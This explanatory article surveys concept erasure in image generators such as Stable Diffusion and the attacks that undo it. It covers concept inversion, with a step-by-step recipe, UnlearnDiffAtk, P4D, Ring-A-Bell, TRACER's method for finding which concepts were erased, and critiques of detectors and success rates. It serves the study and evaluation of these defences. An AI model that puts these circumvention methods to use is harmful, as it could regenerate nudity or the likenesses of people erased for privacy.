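# Adversarial prompts that recover concepts erased from image generators

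## What concept erasure does and what it claims

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator, or the way it samples, to stop it from producing a chosen concept. The concept may be a painter's style, a person's face, a kind of object, or nudity. The original model is the generator before this change, and the erased model is the generator after it. Most of the research concerns Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose developers released its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does.

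That release is a large part of why people want erasure. The first version came with a filter that withheld unsafe images, but anyone running the code could switch it off. Retraining on cleaned data is slow and works only partly, while editing an existing model takes minutes. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images took 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 test prompts, that model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

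### How a diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). A text encoder first processes the prompt. In version 1.4, this encoder comes from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up each token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it), and turns the sequence into vectors that guide image generation.

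The picture starts as seed noise, which is a random latent. A latent is the compressed form of an image in which the model works. The denoiser, a U-Net, takes the noisy latent and the prompt vectors and predicts the noise. The sampler subtracts a little of the predicted noise and runs the denoiser again, often fifty times. A decoder then expands the clean latent into pixels. With a deterministic sampler, the same prompt and seed noise always give the same picture, so a tester can compare the original and erased models from the same seed noise.

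During training, an encoder compresses a real captioned image into a latent $z$, the training program mixes in random noise, and the denoiser has to guess what the noise was. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $t$ is the timestep, which sets the amount of noise, and $z_t$ is the noisy latent. The encoded caption is $c$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser with weights $\theta$. The double bars and the square give the squared distance between the added noise and the denoiser's prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over images, captions, noise and timesteps.

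Sampling adds one more device, classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. Training sometimes leaves the caption out, so the same network learns to predict noise with and without a prompt. At each sampling step the program takes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t,c,t) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right]$$

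The term $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$ is the unconditional prediction, which in practice is the prediction for an empty caption. The term with $c$ in it is the prediction for the prompt, $\alpha$ is the guidance scale (above 1, commonly 7.5), and $\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta$ is the noise estimate that the sampler uses. The expression in square brackets is the direction in which the prompt moves the image, and several erasure methods reverse it.

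The prompt enters the denoiser only through its cross-attention layers. Each of these multiplies the text vectors by two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, to get keys and values. It compares each region of the image with the keys to determine which tokens matter there, then adds the matching values. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues examined the denoiser as it generated two similar cars, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt included the word, while self-attention, which relates parts of the image to each other, contributed both times. This suggests that much of what the model has learned about cars lies outside the cross-attention layers.

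### What the methods change

The most studied method, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, comes from that same paper and works by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further. It aims at a new distribution of images, $P_\theta(x) \propto P_{\theta^*}(x)/P_{\theta^*}(c|x)^\eta$, in which an image $x$ becomes less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$. Taking the gradient of the logarithm and rewriting it as noise predictions gives the training target:

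$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right]$$

The starred weights $\theta^*$ belong to a frozen copy of the original model, $\theta$ are the weights being trained, and $\eta$ sets the guidance strength. The equation is the guidance formula with its sign reversed. Given the words "Van Gogh", the new denoiser should predict what the original would predict when steered away from Van Gogh. The procedure uses the concept's name and 1,000 small updates, and it requires no new images.

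ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and suits artists' names, since it mostly preserves similar styles. ESD-u changes everything except cross-attention and suits concepts such as nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. Increasing the erasure strength $\eta$ removes more of the concept but also does more damage to unrelated ones. In Gandikota and colleagues' nudity tests, $\eta=1$ erased 83% of cases and cut accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%, while $\eta=10$ erased 92% and cut it by 34%.

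Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, replace the target concept with a broader "anchor" concept instead of steering the model away from the target. The user picks the anchor, such as "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat or "painting" for Van Gogh. About five minutes of fine-tuning then make the denoiser's prediction for the target prompt match its prediction for the anchor prompt.

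*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes the denoiser on a few pictures of the concept until its image regions stop attending to the concept's tokens. This can take as little as 30 seconds.

*Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) erases concepts with methods from continual learning, which are normally used to stop networks from forgetting. It trains the model to produce substitute images for the erased name, such as ordinary middle-aged men for "Brad Pitt" or, in one demonstration, clowns. It also penalizes changes to the weights that most affect the output, and keeps training the model on other prompts so that it doesn't forget them.

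Closed-form editing does without gradual training. Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, rewrites the key and value matrices of cross-attention by solving

$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E}\lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^*\rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\rVert_2^2$$

where $E$ is the list of embeddings to erase, $c_i^*$ is the replacement for each ("art" for an artist's name, say), $P$ is the list to preserve, and $W^{\text{old}}$ and $W$ are the matrix before and after. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so the edit takes less than a minute. It could erase 100 artists at once with little loss of image quality; at 500, quality collapsed.

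Some methods steer sampling without changing the model's weights. A negative prompt replaces the empty caption in the guidance formula with the unwanted concept, so every step moves away from that concept. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) keeps the empty caption and subtracts a separate safety term from the guidance direction before it is scaled. To preserve the overall composition, the term acts only after a warm-up period and only on the elements of the latent that the prompt would push towards the concept.

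Some later methods build attacks into the erasure procedure, though they vary widely in how well they resist new attacks. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. RECE makes closed-form edits in rounds, each removing embeddings that can still regenerate the concept. STEREO first searches for adversarial prompts, then fine-tunes the model against them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) lists two more: Receler, which adds adapters (small extra modules) for robustness, and AdvUnlearn, which fine-tunes the CLIP text encoder against attacks.

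Much of the evidence on all these methods comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, but the ideas also apply to newer models. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes EraseAnything, which adapts the ESD loss to rectified-flow transformers such as Flux, which predict a velocity instead of noise. UCE can be applied to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026).

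### What the early papers claimed

Researchers argued for editing a model's weights on the grounds that filters are easier to circumvent. In the ESD abstract, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method removes concepts permanently and "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". They concluded that developers could distribute the edited weights safely. Their project page makes a weaker claim, that the method is "not easy to circumvent because it modifies weights". The UCE paper claims that removing knowledge from the weights is harder to circumvent than filtering the output.

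Users cannot switch off an edit to a model's weights, which is a real advantage over a filter. The separate claim that nobody can recover the concept from the edited weights by other means does not follow from this.

Some authors were more careful in their claims. Kumari and colleagues reported that after they had erased Van Gogh, the title of his painting *The Starry Night* still produced the painting. They also said that a user with the weights could train the concept back in, and that they could not rule out someone optimising a prompt to reach it. Zhang and colleagues rejected blacklisting a token because a user could recover the concept by learning a new embedding for it, so the model would not really have forgotten it. Yet they defined forgetting as the disentanglement of "concept prompts and visual contents". By that definition, a model can forget Van Gogh and still be able to paint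 in his style, as long as his name no longer makes it do so.

### How they tested it

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues tested erasure mostly by asking for the concept by name. For artists, they used prompts such as "Art by [artist]" and had 13 people rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each image was to be by the same artist as five real works. Real works scored 3.85, the original model's imitations 3.21, and images from ESD-x 1.12. For objects, they used the prompt "an image of a [class name]" and ran an image classifier on 500 pictures per class. Average accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. Accuracy on churches was still 54.2% after erasure, because the edit had removed distinctive details such as crosses but left the buildings.

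Other groups worked in much the same way. Heng and Soh wrote 50 prompts for each celebrity, all containing the name. Zhang and colleagues used the prompt "a photo of X". Kumari and colleagues also tried small misspellings, and found that these recovered the concept when only the text embedding had been edited, but not when the cross-attention layers had been.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) later ran the name test on seven erasure methods in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They used the same protocol for every method, with the prompt "A photo of a [object name]" and ten object classes.

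| Method | Where it acts | Average accuracy on the erased object |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 77.9% |
| Ablating Concepts | Weights | 0.04% |
| ESD | Weights | 0.2% |
| UCE | Weights | 2.9% |
| Forget-Me-Not | Weights | 3.9% |
| Selective Amnesia | Weights | 10.6% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | Sampling | 23.0% |
| Negative prompt | Sampling | 28.6% |

On this test the weight edits look close to perfect, and clearly better than steering, but the numbers are less reliable than they seem. Pham and colleagues trained their own object models from the released scripts and got 0.8% for ESD on churches, where the original paper reported 54.2%. A method's score evidently depends on the particular run, so anyone judging an erased model needs a fresh baseline for that model.

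The main test that didn't rely on naming the concept was I2P, the set of 4,703 prompts mentioned above, which Schramowski and colleagues collected from real users. Many of its prompts lead to nudity or violence without mentioning either. ESD-u cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Selective Amnesia did worse, and Heng and Soh traced its failures mostly to prompts that contained no explicit terms but invoked artistic styles or figures associated with nudity. I2P is therefore a harder test than prompting with the concept's name, but its prompts predate these models, and nobody chose them to defeat a particular edit.

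### Why a clean picture proves little

Suppose an erased model receives "a photo of a church" and returns a street with no church in it. This shows only that the prompt, with this seed noise, did not lead to a church. A model that had lost the concept altogether could give the same result as one that had merely stopped responding to the word. Diffusion models nearly always return a coherent image, even, as Lu and colleagues point out, when the prompt is a random string of letters.

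The equations give some reason to suspect the second. ESD's target applies when $c$ is the erased name, and UCE's sums run over the embeddings on its two lists. Neither objective directly constrains the result for a vector far from all of those, so such a vector might still produce keys and values close to the ones that used to mean "church". ESD-x and UCE also leave every layer outside cross-attention unchanged, including the self-attention layers that helped to draw a car when the prompt didn't contain "car". ESD-u and fine-tuning of the whole network change those layers too, and we can't tell from the equations alone how much of the concept survives.

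Pham and colleagues hypothesize that erasure may amount to a form of input filtering, which looks effective because its developers tested only the original name and a few related prompts. Lu and colleagues distinguish avoidance, where the edit steers the model away from a concept it can still draw, from removal, where the concept becomes unlikely under any input. A model edited in either way can pass every name test described here. Telling the two apart requires inputs that the people who made the edit did not plan for.

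## Setting up a test: access, prompts, detectors and success rates

An attack is a systematic search for inputs that the makers of an edit did not plan for. The available search methods depend on how much of the system the attacker can access. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use the standard division into white-box and black-box attacks. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can use gradients to improve a prompt, while a black-box attacker sees only the outputs. This division is too coarse for erased models, because the original model and its text encoder may be public even when the erased model's weights are not.

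| Access | What it allows | Attacks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the erased model | Computing gradients through the denoiser; feeding it any embedding or latent | Concept inversion (learns a new embedding), UnlearnDiffAtk (searches for prompt words), TINA+ (works from latents, without text) |
| Weights of the original model as well | Using the original's predictions as a target; comparing the two sets of weights | P4D (searches for prompt words), TRACER (identifies the erased concepts) |
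| Text encoder only | Comparing prompts as vectors, without generating images | Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion (both build prompts) |
| Queries only | Sending prompts and looking at the pictures | PLA and ZIUM (both search for prompts), hand-written paraphrases |

More access doesn't always make an attack faster. P4D has to run the original denoiser beside the erased one, while UnlearnDiffAtk needs only the erased model. In the object tests in *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), P4D took about 44 minutes per prompt and UnlearnDiffAtk took about 31.

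A full description of the attacker also covers what the attacker knows and can't do. Pham and colleagues assume the attacker has the model's weights after erasure, knows the erasure method, can find example pictures and has a fair amount of computing power. They don't let the attacker change the weights, because anyone who can fine-tune the model could simply teach it the concept again.

Papers use the labels "black-box" and "white-box" loosely. The "black-box" tests in *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) use ready-made sets of adversarial prompts, including some from P4D, which is a white-box attack. A low score on these tests means that the erased model resists those existing prompts, not that it would resist P4D run afresh against its own weights.

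### Does the attacker need to know what is missing?

Most attacks require knowing which concept to recover. Concept inversion needs pictures of the concept, and UnlearnDiffAtk needs at least one. A developer testing its own model can easily meet these requirements, but an outsider may not know what the developer erased.

Deng, Li and colleagues showed in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (October 2026) that the weights can reveal which concept was erased. Their program, TRACER, subtracts each original weight matrix from its edited version to get a difference $\Delta W$. An edit aimed at "church" should act strongly on the vector for "church" and only weakly on most others, so the differences carry a trace of the target. For each changed matrix, TRACER computes $\Delta W^\top \Delta W$, which measures how strongly the edit acts on each input direction. It rescales these products and adds up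 those from matrices that receive the same kind of input to form a "footprint" $G$.

Next it puts every entry in a large vocabulary through the network in neutral phrases such as "a photo of a church". It suppresses the directions that many words share and scales each result to a vector $x_c$ of length one. The score of a single candidate $c$ is

$$\phi(c) = \frac{x_c^\top G\, x_c}{\operatorname{tr}(G)}$$

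where the trace $\operatorname{tr}(G)$, the sum of the diagonal entries, is the footprint's total energy. The score is the share of that energy that lies along the candidate's direction. TRACER picks the best candidate, then the one that explains most of what is left, and sets the length of the list at the point where the remaining candidates stop standing out. This takes seconds and generates no images.

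Deng and colleagues counted a result as correct only if the list contained every erased concept and nothing else. They tested twelve erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a few more on newer image and video models. Accuracy was 100% in most settings, with a low of 92% for images, when ESD had erased ten styles together, and 90% for video. Comparing pictures from before and after the edit worked much worse. When ESD had erased five objects, that approach found 16.2% of them, even when given the number of erased objects, while TRACER found them all. Erasure also damages neighbouring concepts, so the pictures are a poor guide to which concepts were targeted.

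TRACER works only if the attacker has the weights of both the original and the edited model, and if its vocabulary contains the erased concept. It fails when the erasure acts only during sampling, as a negative prompt does, because there are no edited weights to compare. Deng and colleagues did not test it on faces, because in preliminary checks the erasure methods had damaged too much else. Their tests therefore don't cover their own example of a secret list, a list of people whose identities a provider has erased for privacy. For objects and styles, a developer who publishes an edited copy of a public model should assume that attackers can work out what was erased.

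### Prompts and detectors

Once the target is known, a test needs prompts that should produce it and a detector to check whether they did. Researchers have settled on a few standard choices.

| Concept | Usual prompts | Usual detector | Counted as present when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | I2P | NudeNet, which looks for body parts | An exposed part scores above a threshold |
| Other harmful content | I2P | Q16, a classifier built on CLIP | The image scores as inappropriate |
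| Objects | Prompts for Imagenette classes | ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet | The object is the top guess |
| Painting styles | Prompts naming the painter | A 129-class classifier fine-tuned on the WikiArt collection | The painter is among the top 1, 3 or 10 guesses |
| Identities | Prompts naming the person | GIPHY Celebrity Detector | The person is the top match |

I2P gives a seed with every prompt, so different groups can start from the same noise. Most of its 4,703 prompts have little to do with nudity. Pham and colleagues ran them all through Stable Diffusion 1.4, and NudeNet flagged only 382 images, about 8%. Gandikota and colleagues had reported 796 for the same prompts and model version, so the two groups must have generated or counted differently. Zhang, Jia and colleagues used subsets of 142 prompts for nudity, 756 for violence and 727 for illegal activity,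 so their nudity rates are not comparable with counts over the full set.

Imagenette is a set of ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart, including churches, parachutes, garbage trucks and a fish called the tench. Zhang, Jia and colleagues had GPT-4 write 50 prompts for each of four classes and checked that the original model could draw the object from these prompts. Without this check, a low score after an attack can be mistaken for a failed attack. Pham and colleagues found that concept inversion raised an ESD model's score on cassette players from 0.2% to only 6.2%, but this was nearly the original model's score of 6.4%.

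For styles, the success rate depends heavily on how many of the classifier's top predictions count. When UnlearnDiffAtk was used on an ESD model with Van Gogh's style erased, the style was the top prediction in 32% of cases and among the top three in 76%. Zhang, Jia and colleagues argue from the images that counting only the top prediction is too strict. But counting the top three also raises the rate without any attack, from 2% to 16%. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts the top ten.

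### When the detector is wrong

NudeNet is the most common detector and the most disputed. "Attack success by NudeNet" can mean quite different things in different papers because they set different thresholds and count different body parts. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* uses a threshold of 0.45, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raises it to 0.8 to offset false positives. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies as nudity. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) counts only four labels, none of which covers those body parts.

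The choice of detector can change a result several-fold. Farashah and colleagues scored the same pictures from the unedited FLUX.1-dev, a newer image generator, with NudeNet and with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge safety. On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the pictures and LlavaGuard flagged 11.5%. Many of the NudeNet hits they inspected among pictures generated after erasure showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. Part of the gap comes from the detectors' different definitions of what to flag, rather than from error.

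In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked their own erased model with UnlearnDiffAtk, and NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases. A stricter check, which combined LlavaGuard with NudeNet, found no recognizable nudity in any of them. NudeNet's false alarms included blurred patches, armour and puppets. On 83 images that the researchers had labelled, the stricter check raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 real cases, so this check, which they designed themselves, favours their own defence.

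NudeNet also misses nudity. In a test on real images, *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports 21.06% missed detections and 0.11% false ones. Xiang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in generated images, so a detector's error rate on real images is a poor guide to its error rate on an erased model's output.

Object and face detectors have similar problems. The ImageNet classifier often labels generic fish and fishing scenes as tench, so Xiang and colleagues declined to report a tench score. Their celebrity test counted eight successful attacks for Taylor Swift across Ring-A-Bell, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, but none of the eight pictures looked like her.

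Errors can also make the defence look more effective than it is. An image with no face, for example, counts as a successfully erased identity. Farashah and colleagues checked how often each model still drew a face when asked for an erased celebrity. ESD did so only 66.0% to 73.6% of the time, so part of its apparent success came from failing to draw people properly.

Detector errors inflate success rates more when an attacker uses the same detector to search for prompts and to score the results. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless images. If the errors are independent, an attacker who tries 40 candidate prompts and keeps the first flagged image has a $1 - 0.98^{40}$, or 55%, chance of a "success" on a model that cannot generate the concept at all. Following the detector's gradients could make this worse, because the search then optimizes for images that fool the detector. Some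 attacks use an external classifier for guidance. UnlearnDiffAtk uses the erased model's own denoiser instead, but selecting among candidates with the scoring detector would still inflate its results. The remedy is to score the final images with a second detector not used in the search and to check a sample by eye.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of test prompts for which the detector finds the erased concept in the output. Zhang, Jia and colleagues split it into the share of prompts that produce the concept without an attack and the share that produce it only with one, and their headline rate is the sum of the two.

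Their church test against ESD shows why the split matters. They used 50 prompts. Without an attack, 14% of them, or 7 prompts, still gave a church. With UnlearnDiffAtk the figure was 60%, or 30 prompts. The attack therefore added 23 successes, and it could only have added them among the 43 prompts that ESD had blocked. The share of blocked prompts that it broke is

$$b = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{1 - s_0} = \frac{0.60 - 0.14}{1 - 0.14} \approx 0.53$$

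where $s_0$ is the success rate without an attack and $s_1$ the rate with it. The same calculation for all four objects gives:

| Object | Erasure method | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | Blocked prompts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | ESD | 14% | 60% | 23 of 43 (53%) |
| Church | Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 96% | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| Parachute | ESD | 4% | 54% | 25 of 48 (52%) |
| Parachute | Forget-Me-Not | 46% | 100% | 27 of 27 (100%) |
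| Tench | ESD | 2% | 36% | 17 of 49 (35%) |
| Tench | Forget-Me-Not | 42% | 100% | 29 of 29 (100%) |
| Garbage truck | ESD | 2% | 24% | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| Garbage truck | Forget-Me-Not | 40% | 98% | 29 of 30 (97%) |

The success rate under attack needs to appear beside the rate without an attack, because neither the total nor the increase is enough on its own. On churches, UnlearnDiffAtk raised the rate by similar amounts for ESD (46 points) and Forget-Me-Not (44 points), but it succeeded on about half of the prompts that ESD had blocked and nearly all of those that Forget-Me-Not had blocked. The total can also mislead, as when UnlearnDiffAtk scored 94% on Van Gogh's style against UCE, although 62% of the prompts had already worked without it.

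Fifty prompts is also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for 23 out of 43 is roughly 39% to 67%. On the same church test, P4D scored 56% and UnlearnDiffAtk scored 60%, a difference of two prompts, which is too small to rank the two attacks.

Running the attack on the original model also provides a baseline. Xiang and colleagues did this with PEZ, a general method for finding prompt words, and it produced Van Gogh's style in only 40% of cases before erasure. Its 2% success rate against ESD should therefore be compared with 40% rather than 100%.

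Adding random words to prompts is an attack that takes no skill. In the nudity test against ESD, the original prompts succeeded 20.42% of the time, random additions with up to 40 tries succeeded 57.75% of the time, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 76.05% of the time. Someone who could only send prompts and look at the results could therefore have achieved about two-thirds of UnlearnDiffAtk's improvement over the original prompts.

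## Learning a new word that brings the concept back

An attacker who has the erased model's weights can invent a new word, whereas adding random words to a prompt only recombines the text encoder's existing vocabulary. This is possible because the text encoder will process any list of numbers of the right length as an embedding, even if it doesn't belong to a real word.

The method for finding such a word is called textual inversion. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, originally designed it to let people put their own cat or favourite toy into generated scenes. The user supplies three to five pictures. The program adds a placeholder word to the vocabulary, gives it the embedding of a rough description such as "cat", and adjusts that embedding, but not the model, until sentences containing the placeholder lead the model to reproduce the pictures. A single embedding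 captured details that human-written captions missed, such as the colour pattern on a teapot.

### Turning the method on an erased model

Pham and colleagues applied this to erased models and called the attack concept inversion. (Later papers often label it CCE, after the title of theirs.) For a model with churches erased, it works like this:

1. Collect example pictures of churches. Pham and colleagues used 30 pictures for an object, 25 for a face and 6 for a painting style.
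2. Load the erased model and freeze all its weights.
3. Add a placeholder word to the vocabulary and give it an embedding $v$.
4. Take an example picture, compress it into a latent and mix in noise. Run the denoiser on the result with a caption such as "a photo of" followed by the placeholder.
5. Compare the predicted noise with the noise that went in, and shift $v$ slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
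6. Repeat steps 4 and 5. Pham and colleagues did this 1,000 times for most concepts and 5,000 times for faces, with four pictures at a time.
7. Use the placeholder in new prompts wherever the word "church" would have gone.

The program is solving

$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_{z,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_*, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $c_*$ is the encoded caption with $v$ in the placeholder's position, and $v_*$ is the best embedding found. This is the loss from ordinary training, but training adjusts the weights $\theta$, whereas here they stay fixed and only $v$ changes. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, $v$ is a list of 768 numbers.

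An attacker with access to the weights can backpropagate the error to $v$. Knowing the erasure method matters when the erasure happens during sampling, because the attacker then has to change the loss. The attack needs only modest computing power. Pham and colleagues used one A100 GPU. In *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 656 seconds to learn one word in 500 steps, and reused each word across 900 combinations of prompt and seed noise.

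The attacker must also be able to feed an embedding into the model, which isn't possible on a website that takes only typed text. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the attack's practical use. They present the attack mainly as a way to find out what erasure methods do.

### When the sampler does the erasing

Plain textual inversion worked against the five methods that edit weights, but it failed against negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion. These two leave the denoiser unchanged, so the original word "church" already gives a low loss. The search can therefore settle on an embedding that behaves much like "church", the word the sampler is set up to counter.

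Let $\epsilon_\varnothing$ be the denoiser's prediction for an empty caption, $\epsilon_c$ its prediction for the erased concept's name and $\epsilon_*$ its prediction for the learned word, all from the same noisy latent. With a negative prompt, the sampler uses the noise estimate

$$\epsilon_c + \alpha\left[\epsilon_* - \epsilon_c\right]$$

in which $\epsilon_c$ has taken the place of $\epsilon_\varnothing$. If the learned word acts just like the concept's name, the two terms in the brackets cancel. The guidance that normally strengthens the prompt's effect disappears.

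Pham and colleagues therefore changed the loss to include the sampler's arithmetic:

$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \big(\epsilon_\varnothing + \alpha[\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing]\big) - \big(\epsilon_c + \alpha[\epsilon_* - \epsilon_c]\big)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The first large parenthesis holds the estimate that an ordinary sampler would compute for the concept's name. The other holds the estimate from the sampler with the negative prompt when it receives the learned word. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

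$$\epsilon_* - \epsilon_\varnothing = \left(2 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\left[\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing\right]$$

At the usual guidance scale of 7.5, the factor is about 1.87, so to cancel the negative prompt completely, the learned word has to push the image towards a church almost twice as strongly as the word "church" does.

Safe Latent Diffusion needs a similar correction, with its safety term in place of the negative prompt, so the learned word has to add back what that term subtracts. The safety term has momentum, meaning that its value at one timestep depends on its values at earlier ones, and storing them all during the search takes a lot of memory. Pham and colleagues therefore approximated the term from 35 evenly spaced timesteps and trained on one picture at a time. The attack overcame the weak and medium settings and, in most cases, the strong one. The maximum setting was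 the hardest to overcome, but it can also change the content of a picture completely.

Anyone who has the weights could run the model without the negative prompt or the safety term, so these two attacks are more useful as tests of whether steering still works on unusual inputs than as threats.

### Results on seven methods

Pham and colleagues attacked all seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested ten Imagenette objects and two actors, with 500 pictures for each, and six styles. For the styles, 50 people rated each picture against five real works, much as in the ESD study. For nudity, they used the full I2P set. The averages over the erasure methods were:

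| Test | Original model | Erased model, no attack | Erased model, learned word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (classifier accuracy) | 77.9% | 9.89% | 57.94% |
| Identities (classifier accuracy) | 90.9% | 8.15% | 67.13% |
| Styles (human rating out of 5) | Below 3.7 | 1.31 | 3.7 |
| Nudity (detected body parts) | 99.75 | 26.2 | 170.93 |

The 67.13% for identities is the average for four of the methods, while the average of all seven results is 65.6%. The published conference version gives four-method averages for objects too, so it reports a rise from 13.68% to 68.8% for the same experiment.

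Pham and colleagues conclude that concept inversion can "fully" circumvent all seven methods, which is stronger than their object results support. The learned words reached 79.5% against Safe Latent Diffusion and 76.2% against negative prompts, about the same as the original model, as expected when the original weights are still there. They reached between 40.3% (Selective Amnesia) and 60.1% (ESD) against the five methods that edit the weights. Much of the ability to draw these objects had survived those edits, but either the edits had damaged some of it or the search had not found the best embeddings.

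The learned words also reproduced artists' styles better than the original model did. Pham and colleagues fitted each word to real pictures by the artist, which may make it a better guide to the style than the artist's name.

### Why the nudity comparison favours the attack

The erased models produced more nudity detections than the original model, 170.93 against 99.75, but the prompts were different, so these counts can't show that erasure made the models worse. The original model received the I2P prompts as written, and most of them have nothing to do with nudity. The erased models received the same 4,703 prompts with the learned word for the erased concept in front of every one. Pham and colleagues had also trained that word on the 382 pictures that NudeNet flagged when the original model ran these prompts. A fair comparison would put an equivalent word in front of the original model's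 prompts too.

These counts are averages over eight body-part labels, which include feet and armpits. For the original model, that makes 798 detections in total, almost the same as the 796 Gandikota and colleagues reported. The figures 796 and 382 probably differ because the first is a count of body parts and the second is a count of pictures.

The results behind the average also vary widely by erasure method. The learned word raised the count for Ablating Concepts from 12.5 to 252.63, but for Selective Amnesia only from 2.5 to 5.

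### A later test with other objects

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar attack on ten everyday classes, such as airplanes and cats. They learned a separate word from each reference picture and used a different detector, GroundingDINO, which looks for whatever object the tester names. For comparison, they also tried Ring-A-Bell, an attack that builds prompts from ordinary tokens. The table gives the share of pictures that contained the erased object.

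| Method | Concept's name | Ring-A-Bell prompts | Learned word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% | 91.1% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% | 90.4% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% | 56.0% |

Receler includes training against adversarial prompts, and Ring-A-Bell prompts did no better against it than the concept's name. But the learned word still recovered the object more than half the time. A model that passes a test with adversarial text can therefore still fail one with learned embeddings.

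### One concept, many embeddings

A developer might hope to find the learned word and block it. This would work only if few embeddings could evoke the concept.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, looked for more of them with a method they call Diverse Inversion. It learns a whole set of embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_n$ with the same noise-prediction loss, under two constraints:

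$$\operatorname{sim}(v_i, v_{\text{name}}) \in [a,b], \qquad \operatorname{sim}(v_i, v_j) \in [a',b'] \;\text{ for } i \neq j$$

Here $\operatorname{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The first constraint limits how close each embedding can be to the concept's name, and the second keeps the embeddings from being near-copies of each other. The full problem is hard to optimize, so they approximated it by running ordinary inversion many times from random starting points.

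They found 100 embeddings per concept, spread evenly over five bands of similarity to the concept's name. In the original model, embeddings at a wide range of distances from "Van Gogh" produced his style. In the ESD model with Van Gogh erased, embeddings close to his name no longer produced his style, but distant ones still did. Plain inversion tends to find distant embeddings anyway. In 50 runs for Van Gogh, the similarities to his name clustered around zero. The evidence for the ESD model is a row of sample pictures for one painter, without a success rate, so it shows that distant embeddings can work but not how often they do.

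SubAttack, a method by Chen and colleagues, builds each new word as a weighted sum of existing embeddings, with no negative weights. After learning one word, the program removes its direction from the whole vocabulary and searches again, so every new word is at right angles to the earlier ones. On an ESD model with churches erased, five such words recovered the church in 91.3% of cases, compared with 82.0% for concept inversion and 9.3% for the ordinary prompts. The result shows that one concept can have several quite different embeddings. It doesn't show that SubAttack's individual words are better, because SubAttack had five tries per case and concept inversion had one.

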